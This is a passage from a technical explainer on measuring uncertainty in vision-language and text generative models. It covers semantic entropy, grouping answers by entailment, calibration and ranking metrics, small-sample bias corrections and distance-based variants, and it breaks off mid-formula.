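# Measuring uncertainty in multimodal generative models by cross-modal consistency and entropy

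## What does it mean to measure a generative model's uncertainty?

Multimodal generative models take in or produce more than one modality, or kind of data, such as text, images, audio or video. Researchers have worked most on the vision-language model, which takes an image and some text and produces text. All of these models can produce fluent outputs that are wrong, and users can't tell from the fluency whether an output is right. Uncertainty estimation assigns an output an uncertainty score without looking up the right answer. The score should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. When the score is high, a system can hold back the answer, ask for a better photograph or send the question to a person.

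*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how measuring uncertainty can go wrong. The researchers showed a vision-language model an ambiguous image of a bag, and it answered "pouch". It gave the same answer every time they reran it with some randomness switched on, which looks like certainty. They then added noise too faint to change what the image depicts or how it looks to a person, and ran the same model again. The answers included "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". Since the model looks certain under one procedure and unsure under the other, it matters a good deal what each procedure measures.

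In this literature, a "correct" answer nearly always means one that matches a reference answer, often as judged by another model. The model's answer, "pouch", counted as wrong because the reference answer was "bag", although a pouch is a kind of bag and the answer arguably deserved some credit.

### Outputs as draws from a distribution

For a given input *x* (here the image and the question together), a generative model defines a probability for every possible output *y*. Models that produce text build it from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

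$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already produced. Sampling means drawing from this distribution: pick a token at random according to the probabilities, append it, and repeat until the answer ends. Ten runs give ten answers, which may or may not agree.

The temperature *T* sets how much they vary. The model computes a raw score $z_k$ for each token *k*, and the probability of drawing that token is

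$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At *T* = 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and in the limit of zero the model always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose that at *T* = 1 "pouch" has probability 0.8 and "bag" 0.2, odds of four to one. At *T* = 0.5 the odds become sixteen to one and the probability of "pouch" rises to 0.94. At *T* = 2 the odds become two to one and it falls to 0.67. The spread of the samples therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses. Ta and colleagues follow a common procedure in which they evaluate one greedy answer and draw ten more at *T* = 1 only as evidence about it.

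Ten samples can easily miss a rare answer. If "pouch" has probability 0.99, all ten samples will be "pouch" about 90% of the time. More samples would produce an occasional "bag", but they can only reveal uncertainty already in the distribution, and there seems to have been very little for the original image of the bag.

### Spread, correctness and ambiguity

People use "uncertainty" to mean at least three things. The first is the spread of a model's outputs for a given input and temperature, which anyone who can run the model can measure. The second is the probability that a given output is correct. This depends on the world as well as the model, so estimating it requires some known correct answers. The third is ambiguity in the input, since a picture or question can support several answers regardless of which model is used.

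Spread and error sometimes go together. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that was asked what the drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary wrong answers confabulations. Here the samples vary because the model lacks a fact, so the variation is a reasonable sign that an answer may be wrong.

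But samples can also differ when none of them is wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark: what is it called when you mix up the letters of a word? "Anagram" and "dyslexia" are both valid answers. If a model alternates between them, its samples reflect the question's two readings, but a score based on spread will flag a likely error. The image of the bag has the opposite problem. It is ambiguous, but the model's samples all agree on a wrong answer.

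Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, list further reasons why acceptable outputs differ. The task may be open-ended, such as continuing a story. People with different backgrounds may answer the same question differently. The same meaning can also be worded in many ways. None of this variation indicates a mistake, and Baan and colleagues remark that it is not obvious why a model's output distribution should indicate error.

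Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty scores on text questions. When questions had little ambiguity, low uncertainty went with few errors and high uncertainty with many, but on highly ambiguous questions the error rate was similar whether the score was low or high. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report that existing estimators fall close to random performance on ambiguous data. Both studies used only text, but there is no obvious reason to expect better results with images, since a picture adds another possible source of ambiguity.

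### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning traditionally distinguishes between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input or the task, such as a blurred photograph, a vague question or a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. More training should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. If the split worked, developers could use it to tell when more data would help and when the input itself was at fault.

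The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is hard to apply even to the bag. Ta and colleagues set out to measure the ambiguity of images, which is aleatoric on the usual definition, yet they describe their noisy copies as a probe of "visual epistemic uncertainty". This inconsistency is not unusual. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found that they contradict one another in examples far simpler than a photograph. Suppose a learner must estimate the probability of a "yes", and training has left it with exactly two candidates, 0 and 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining candidates, it is at its maximum, because the two could not disagree more. If it depends on how many candidates remain, it is close to its minimum, because training has eliminated all the others. If it means distance from the training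 data, it cannot be determined without knowing where the input lies.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve leaves some error, however much data is collected. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others consider it reducible because a curve would remove it.

Even if we set aside how to define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, they are hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with a wide range of methods in which estimates of the two ranked inputs in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Both estimates also performed about equally well on the tasks that only one of them was supposed to suit.

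Generative models add another difficulty because they can hold a conversation. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out and doesn't name a country. No amount of training can reveal which release date the user wants, so the uncertainty seems aleatoric. But the model can generate a follow-up question, and the user's answer would remove the uncertainty. Whether the uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on whether one counts the follow-up question as part of the situation. The same applies to the bag, where a second photograph from another angle might resolve the uncertainty.

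Baan and colleagues instead argue that the traditional split conflates the source of uncertainty (data or model) with whether anyone can reduce it. For example, human answers in a dataset may vary because the annotators had loose guidelines. That uncertainty comes from the data, yet better guidelines would reduce it. Uncertainty about a model's parameters comes from the model, but a developer who never represents it cannot reduce it. They therefore chart source and reducibility on separate axes. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on both critiques and sorts uncertainty in vision-language models by whether it arises in the image, the question, or the fit between the two. These categories at least correspond to what a user can do, which is to retake the photograph, rephrase the question or hand the case to someone else.

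Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the old terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", because they convey the rough intention behind a method and still matter in choosing which examples to train on next. They ask only that authors state which definition they mean. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) classes variation between sampling runs as a mixture of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the two. A score computed from sampled answers therefore measures total uncertainty, including any that comes from ambiguity, even if it is labelled "epistemic".

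### Two families of scores, and two cheaper signals

Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over possible outcomes, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. One family of methods samples several outputs and computes their entropy, often after grouping answers that share a meaning, which gives semantic entropy. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption that the less certain a model is of the right answer, the more its sampled wrong answers will differ.

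The other family of methods looks for cross-modal consistency, meaning agreement between content in different modalities. These methods may compare a model's answers to the same question posed as text and as an image. They may also check an answer against the image with a grounding model, a separate model that scores whether an image supports a piece of text. *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding* (Padhi, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind this check, which is that the image is more likely to contain evidence for a correct answer than for an incorrect one.

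Both assumptions generally hold, but not always. The bag is an exception to the entropy assumption, since the model's samples agreed even though it did not have the reference answer. A grounding model might not have detected the error either, because a picture of a bag also supports "pouch" fairly well.

Two other signals require less computation because neither needs repeated sampling. One is the probability that the model assigned to its own tokens. This requires access to the model's internals, which many commercial systems withhold, and it mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about the wording. For example, a model that is confident the answer is Paris may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". The other signal is the confidence the model states when asked. Anyone can obtain this number, but it is itself generated text, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales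 with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that such self-reports are often on the wrong scale.

### How to tell a good score from a bad one

To test an uncertainty score, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and compare the scores with the model's errors. Three measures are common, and six answers are enough to illustrate them. The numbers in this table are invented, and confidence is one minus uncertainty.

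| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Accuracy on this answer and those above it | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.85 | no | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | yes | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.65 | yes | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.30 | no | 0.67 | 0.67 |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Two wrong answers and four right ones make eight pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Answer 6 is more uncertain than all four right answers, and answer 3 is more uncertain than answers 1 and 2 but less uncertain than 4 and 5. Six of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and chance is 0.5.

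On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, Lau and colleagues obtained 0.633 with the best single-run measure based on token probabilities and 0.572 by asking the model for its confidence. Their method, which combines the diversity of sampled answers with the probabilities the model gave them, reached 0.849 with two samples. Sampling does not always do better, however. When Ta and colleagues tested the model LLaVA-NeXT on OKVQA, where the questions require outside knowledge, average token entropy scored 0.729, while semantic entropy, which uses sampled answers, scored 0.685.

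**ECE**, expected calibration error, asks whether the confidence numbers mean what they appear to mean. Of all the answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. The tester sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weights the gap by the number of answers $n_m$ in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

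With five bins of width 0.2, answers 1 to 3 share a bin (confidence 0.90, accuracy 0.67), answers 4 and 5 share another (confidence 0.70, accuracy 1), and answer 6 has its own (confidence 0.30, accuracy 0). The ECE is 0.27. With two bins of width 0.5, it drops to 0.07, because the overconfident and underconfident answers now share a bin and their gaps between confidence and accuracy largely cancel. The choice of bins can also change the ECE on real test sets, which are much larger.

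ECE also assumes that the score can be read as a probability, which is not true of entropy. Lau and colleagues first rescale each score to run from 0 to 1, so the ECE they report for an entropy score also tests the rescaling.

**AURAC**, the area under the rejection-accuracy curve, simulates a system that refuses to answer when its score indicates low confidence. Farquhar and colleagues define it using the accuracy on the most confident *X*% of questions, across all values of *X*. The fourth column of the table gives these accuracies, and their average, about 0.81, approximates the area. Even a perfect ordering of the same six answers would reach only 0.91, because two of them are wrong. AURAC therefore depends heavily on the model's own accuracy. The method of Lau and colleagues had an AURAC of 0.967 on VQAv2 and 0.207 on a set of video questions, although its AUROC was above 0.8 on both.

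The last column of the table shows why one measure isn't enough. Every answer has the same confidence, 0.67, which is the model's overall accuracy. All six answers therefore fall in one bin where confidence equals accuracy, and the ECE is zero. But the score can't rank the answers, because all eight pairs are ties. With the half credit that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes for ties, the AUROC is 0.5, so a system that used this score to decide which questions to refuse would be choosing at random.

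Milder versions of this occur in real comparisons. Lau and colleagues tested uncertainty measures on eight image, audio and video benchmarks. On average, an entropy computed from token probabilities had a much lower ECE than semantic entropy (0.095 against 0.214) but was worse at finding errors (AUROC of 0.716 against 0.787).

The reverse failure is easier to correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that raising every confidence by the same amount does not change AUROC, so a score can rank answers well even when it is badly calibrated. A developer with some labelled examples can fit a correction. Lau and colleagues did so with a fifth of their image questions and cut their method's average ECE from 0.070 to 0.029. Temperature scaling, another such correction, uses the same formula as sampling temperature, but the developer chooses *T* to bring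 confidence closer to accuracy. No correction of this kind can make the constant score rank answers, because answers that start with equal confidence will still have equal confidence afterwards.

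## How does the spread of sampled answers become an entropy score?

The simplest entropy score treats every distinct answer as a separate outcome. For an input *x*, it is

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log P(y \mid x)$$

where the sum runs over every answer *y* that the model could produce. If *N* answers are equally likely, the entropy is log *N*, the highest value that *N* outcomes allow. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

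Researchers can't list every possible answer, so they sample a few and average −log *P*(*y*) over them to estimate the entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that very improbable answers have very large values of −log *P*(*y*), so one or two of them can dominate the average. Answer length and the many ways of wording an answer also distort the score.

### Why long answers look uncertain

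An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has probability 0.73 and a thirty-token answer 0.04. Their values of −log *P* are 0.32 and 3.16, even though each token has the same probability.

The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities with their average. Both answers then score 0.105. Kuhn and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. That is sometimes roughly right, but a long answer to a trivia question may well be a sign of uncertainty. In their tests, normalisation made a large difference on a dataset with both short and long reference answers, but none on one where nearly all were a word or a short phrase.

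Normalisation can also overcorrect. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how several scores changed with output length in translation, summarisation and arithmetic. A score based on the whole sequence's probability rose with length, while two scores that average over tokens fell. Translation quality hardly depended on length, so both trends were mostly bias in that task. Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line to the scores as a function of length, then subtract it from the scores.

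In mathematical reasoning, however, *TokUR* (2025) found that normalisation made two scores worse at detecting wrong solutions, and that length alone was a competitive predictor of error. For answers about images, *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tried normalising the probabilities in the score of Lau and colleagues. Normalising helped in long-form generation but made only small, inconsistent differences when answers were short.

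### From wordings to meanings

Paraphrase is a more serious problem because adjusting for length doesn't remove it. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now gives 90% of its probability to one city. Semantic entropy adds the probabilities of the two Paris answers together before computing the entropy, which lowers it to 0.33.

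To compute the entropy score, the researcher first samples several answers, usually ten. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so their samples came from a trimmed version of the model's distribution. Kuhn and colleagues had found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best. Higher temperatures produced more of the possible meanings but made the answers less accurate.

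The next step is to test whether two answers mean the same thing. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" are equivalent. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but the reverse fails, so these two answers stay separate. Kuhn and colleagues tested entailment with DeBERTa, a fairly small language-inference model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. Farquhar and colleagues mostly prompted GPT-3.5 to do the same job.

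The procedure then takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. It adds the answer to a group if the test succeeds both ways, and otherwise starts a new group. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons. Checking only one member per group assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. But an imperfect classifier may accept the first two pairs and reject the third, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. *VISTA* (2026), which applies the method to vision-language models, instead tests every pair and treats any connected chain of matches as one group. The order then doesn't matter, but a single false match can join two large groups.

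Each group $C_i$ now needs a probability. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers *s* in the group and divides by the total for all the samples:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} P(s \mid x)}$$

The division is necessary because length-normalised probabilities can add up to more than one. The discrete version ignores token probabilities and counts: if $n_i$ of *M* answers fall in the group, $p_i = n_i/M$. It therefore works with commercial models that reveal only their text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. In either case, the score is

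$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

### A worked example, and what a grouping error does to it

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers name Canberra in various wordings, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The discrete version gives

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.3065 + 0.3612 + 0.2303 = 0.898 \text{ nats}$$

The maximum for ten answers is ln 10 = 2.303, which would require ten different meanings.

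If six answers had named Sydney and three Canberra, the entropy would still be 0.898, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not which city each group names. It gives one score per question, so right and wrong answers to the same question share that score.

The groups themselves may be wrong. This table shows how much the same ten answers can score under different groupings.

| What the grouping does | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
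|---|---|---|
| Groups the answers correctly | 6, 3, 1 | 0.898 |
| Splits the Canberra answers in two | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.280 |
| Merges Sydney with Melbourne | 6, 4 | 0.673 |
| Merges Canberra with Sydney | 9, 1 | 0.325 |
| Merges everything | 10 | 0 |
| Separates everything | ten groups of 1 | 2.303 |

Splitting a group raises the entropy by the group's share of the answers times the entropy of the split within it. For the Canberra answers, the increase is 0.6 × 0.637 = 0.382. Merging two groups lowers the entropy by the same rule, so grouping mistakes change the entropy most when they involve large groups.

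The extreme rows can occur in practice. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) asked a model this same question about Australia, and several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region or history. A short answer doesn't entail the extra claims in a long one, so the test separated them and the entropy came out near its maximum. The revised method extracts a brief answer from each sample and groups those answers. This solves the problem if the user wants only the city's name, but the new score no longer registers the invented details, which were also errors.

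The opposite failure appears with computer code. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), a language-inference model put all the sampled programs into one group for more than 80% of the Python and SQL prompts, and the resulting scores were near chance at identifying incorrect code. Grouping functionally equivalent programs together worked better.

For ordinary answers the error rates are lower but not negligible. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found their classifier right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. On questions with many acceptable answers, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that a newer classifier agreed with a human on about 85% of pairs when the answers had more than one meaning. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 merged pairs and judged 8% clearly wrong. On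 the two trivia datasets in that study, grouping answers by entailment did slightly worse than matching their text. Perhaps very short answers contain so little paraphrase that the classifier mostly adds errors.

Researchers haven't settled whether the classifier's input should include the question. Kuhn and colleagues included it because an answer like "Paris" isn't a statement on its own and can't entail anything. But *Evaluating Escalation Signals* reports that adding a question-and-answer template made its classifier reject nearly identical answers, probably because it hadn't been trained on text in that format. McCabe and colleagues also left the question out.

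Sometimes there is no single right way to group answers. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples gave the launch date of a broadcaster's digital service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. Their method separated the two and reported a likely confabulation, although the difference was probably irrelevant to the person asking. *VISTA* tells its judge to ignore differences in the level of detail, which would group the two dates together. That seems right for a broadcaster but could be wrong for a medical scan, where "a fracture" and "a fracture of the left wrist" may lead to different treatment. *Calibrated?* (2026), which groups answers to medical questions, allows that several groupings may be valid and requires only a reasonable one. But as the table shows, reasonable groupings can produce quite different scores, so two systems' entropies are comparable only if their answers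 are grouped in the same way.

Three different formulas also go by the name semantic entropy. The 2023 paper averaged −log *p* over the groups, giving each group equal weight however few answers it contained. The 2024 paper weighted each group by its probability. Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 score 1.339 under the first formula and 0.898 under the second. The implementation in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) averages over individual samples and doesn't rescale the group probabilities to add up to one.

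### The founding studies

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of language models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. Only the CoQA questions came with a passage to draw on. When the largest model answered a TriviaQA question wrongly, its ten sampled answers contained 3.89 different meanings on average, against 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy identified errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.79 and 0.66 for simply counting the meanings.

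The larger study by Farquhar and colleagues appeared in *Nature* in 2024. It used six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. For each of 400 test questions per dataset, the researchers drew ten answers to compute the entropy and one more at a low temperature as the model's best answer. GPT-4 compared the best answer with the reference. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

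| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it other sampled answers | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The gap of about 0.1 between the two entropies is the best evidence from this period that grouping by meaning is worth the extra work. It is weaker evidence about current models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that their effectiveness depended on both the task and the model.

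Paragraphs required a different procedure, because two biographies of one person can mention different things without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the questions. This method had a higher overall AUROC than the two alternatives they tried. But once the system had refused about a fifth of the questions, asking the model whether the claim was true gave slightly higher accuracy on the rest.

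Farquhar and colleagues state that the method is meant for confabulations. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, falsehoods told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe a mathematics question on which a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer, so the semantic entropy was low despite the error.

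The AUROC of 0.790 nevertheless covers errors of every kind, so Farquhar and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because semantic entropy beat the trained classifier, which could in principle learn to spot any kind of mistake. This argument depends on how good the classifier was, and it was a simple one. The researchers had also withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. Models probably confabulate more often when they answer from memory.

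### Too few samples

Ten answers are a small sample, and entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two meanings, so the true entropy is ln 2 = 0.693. If we draw two answers, half the time they agree and the estimate is 0. Otherwise the estimate is 0.693. The average estimate is 0.347, half the true value.

With more samples, the bias comes mainly from rare meanings that never appear. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, whose third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest appears an average of 0.88 times in ten samples, so it will often be missing. To measure the bias, they used 100 samples per question to approximate the true entropy and tested five language models on four datasets. The discrete version underestimated the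 entropy on average at typical sample sizes. The version that uses token probabilities underestimated it by nearly the same amount, because it also assigns no probability to meanings that were never sampled.

The underestimate is largest for questions with many possible answers, so it can change the ranking of questions and therefore the AUROC. McCabe and colleagues correct for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $f_1$ meanings appear exactly once among *n* samples, the estimated share of the distribution that the samples cover is $1 - f_1/n$. In the Australian example, only Melbourne appears once, so the estimated coverage is 0.9, and a standard correction based on it raises the entropy from 0.898 to 1.057. McCabe and colleagues refined this correction. On a set of biomedical questions, their version reduced the mean squared error of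 ten-sample estimates from 1.64–2.04, depending on the model, to 0.69–0.83.

Grouping errors can hide this bias. A classifier that puts paraphrases in separate groups raises the score, while meanings missing from the sample lower it, so the two errors may offset each other and leave a score that looks about right.

### A Bayesian estimate

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start from a different place. Instead of treating the observed shares as the true probabilities, they consider all the distributions that could have produced the sample and average their entropies. Suppose there are *K* possible meanings, that meaning *j* appeared $c_j$ times in *N* samples, and that a constant α expresses how much weight each meaning has before any data. The belief about the true probabilities is then a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over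 sets of probabilities, and the expected entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. With α = 1 and counts of 6, 3 and 1, the formula gives 0.912 if only three meanings are possible. If five are possible, two of which haven't appeared yet, it gives 1.219.

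The number of possible meanings therefore matters a lot, and nobody knows it in advance. Ciosek and colleagues use a separate set of 200 prompts to estimate how often each number occurs, discard the numbers the current sample rules out, and average over the rest.

The estimator also uses the token probabilities in a new way, to bound the probability of each meaning. If the single sentence "It's Canberra" has probability 0.95, then the meaning Canberra must have at least 0.95, because other sentences can express it too, and all the other meanings together have at most 0.05. The estimator discards any distribution over meanings that violates these bounds. Even one sample is therefore informative, although it has no spread.

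Finally, the method calculates how uncertain its entropy estimate is and keeps sampling until that uncertainty is small enough, so it draws fewer samples for easy questions than for hard ones. On three language models and four datasets, it needed on average 59% as many samples as the method of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten.

The benefit is largest when there are few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, two samples gave an AUROC of 0.737, against 0.670 for the discrete version, while five samples gave 0.763 against 0.734. On a larger Mistral model with five samples, the two were nearly equal, at 0.691 and 0.688. The method also requires sampling before the first question. Ciosek and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of the 200 prompts, or 20,000 in all. If a new application needed as many and then used four fewer samples per question, it would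 take about 5,000 questions to offset the initial sampling.

### When the input includes an image

For a vision-language model, the input *x* consists of an image and a question, but the model still samples text, and the formulas for the groups and the entropy are the same. *HEDGE* (2025) used mutual entailment to group answers to questions about images, alongside a method that requires less compute and is based on the distance between numerical representations of the answers. *VISTA* also uses mutual entailment, and its entailment prompt contains the two answers but not the image.

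Grouping answers without the image can cause errors that don't arise in text-only tasks. Kuhn and colleagues required answers to mean the same thing in context, and here the image is part of the context. If the question is which cup is cracked and the red cup is on the left, "the red one" and "the one on the left" are the same answer. A classifier given only the text lacks the information to match them, so it will put them in separate groups and raise the entropy. The ambiguous bag from the study by Ta and colleagues raises a similar difficulty. "Pouch" entails "bag" but "bag" doesn't entail "pouch", so strict mutual entailment puts the two in separate groups.

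The image affects the entropy score only through the sampled answers, which the calculation doesn't compare with the image. A model could ignore a photograph of a green banana, answer "yellow" ten times because bananas usually are yellow, and get an entropy of zero.

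## What is gained by measuring distances and probabilities instead of counting meanings?

Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. If a model answers "pouch" five times and "bag" five times, the entropy is 0.693. If it answers "pouch" five times and "car" five times, the entropy is still 0.693, although in the first case all the answers name something to carry things in. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *Kernel Language Entropy*, noting that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house".

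To improve on counting meanings, researchers have tried measuring how far apart the answers are and using the probability the model assigned to each answer. On questions about images, distances have so far added little to error detection, and probabilities seem to account for most of the gain.

### Ambiguity and contradiction

Shi, Yue and colleagues argue in *Not All Inconsistency is Equal* that the discrete version of semantic entropy depends largely on the number of groups. In their comparison of two sets of answers from vision-language models, the varied but compatible answers have an entropy of 1.522, while the contradictory answers have an entropy of only 0.971. These figures match the entropies, in bits, of ten answers split 4-4-2 and 6-4, so the compatible answers probably score higher just because they form three groups instead of two.

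To address this, they compute two scores. After grouping the answers, they give each answer weights for how strongly it supports each group, plus a weight for ignorance, which grows when the answer resembles several groups equally. Belief divergence, meant to capture ambiguity, adds up the distances between the groups' average weights. Belief conflict, meant to capture contradiction, compares answers from different groups and averages how much weight they put on incompatible groups. The final score counts the two equally.

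In one constructed test, "cut apple" and "wash banana" contradicted each other, while "cut apple" and "process fruit" differed only in detail. Every existing method that Shi and colleagues tried assigned higher uncertainty to the second pair, but their own method assigned it to the first. Because the example was constructed, it shows that these methods can make this mistake but not how often they do.

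The larger tests covered 13 vision-language models and three benchmarks. The combined score had a higher AUROC than discrete semantic entropy in 37 of the 39 model-benchmark pairs, but the gains were small. They averaged 0.023 on LLaVA-Bench (which has only 60 questions), 0.012 on MM-Vet-V2 and 0.009 on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD. Belief divergence is a sum over pairs of groups, so it still tends to grow with the number of groups.

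Whether ambiguity should raise an uncertainty score depends on what counts as an error. If "pouch" and "bag" are scored as near agreement, the model's answer about the ambiguous bag would be rated fairly safe, even though it counted as wrong in the test.

### Grading similarity

Kernel language entropy replaces the groups with a matrix of similarities between every pair of answers, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to one. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ therefore also add up to one, and the score is their entropy, $-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$. For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The score is 0.199 if the answers are "pouch" and "bag" with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.688 if they are "pouch" and "car" with a similarity of 0.1. When similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares and the score equals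 semantic entropy.

Nikitin and colleagues get the similarities from a language-inference model. Entailment counts as 1, a neutral relation as 0.5 and contradiction as 0, and a smoothing step then makes two answers more similar if both resemble a third. They tested text models on 60 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 2 70B Chat, their method had an average AUROC of 0.79 over five datasets, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy, but asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.77.

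Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, were concerned with longer answers. When each of ten answers forms its own group, discrete semantic entropy is always ln 10, so it can't rank such questions. Their nearest-neighbour entropy skips the grouping:

$$\mathrm{SNNE} = -\frac{\ln S_1 + \dots + \ln S_n}{n}, \qquad S_i = \sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of answers *i* and *j*, and τ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate each sum $S_i$. An answer that closely resembles others lowers the score, and an isolated answer raises it. On five question-answering datasets, the score had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy for both text models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. With a suitable measure of similarity, this formula also reduces to semantic entropy. Both methods can therefore make more distinctions than semantic entropy,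 but those distinctions do not necessarily correspond to errors.

Ta and colleagues object that wording can inflate distances. If ten answers mean the same thing in different words, the distances between them are still above zero, so an average over all pairs reports disagreement where there is none. They therefore group the answers first, choose the most central answer in each group as its prototype $p_k$, and compute

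$$u = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

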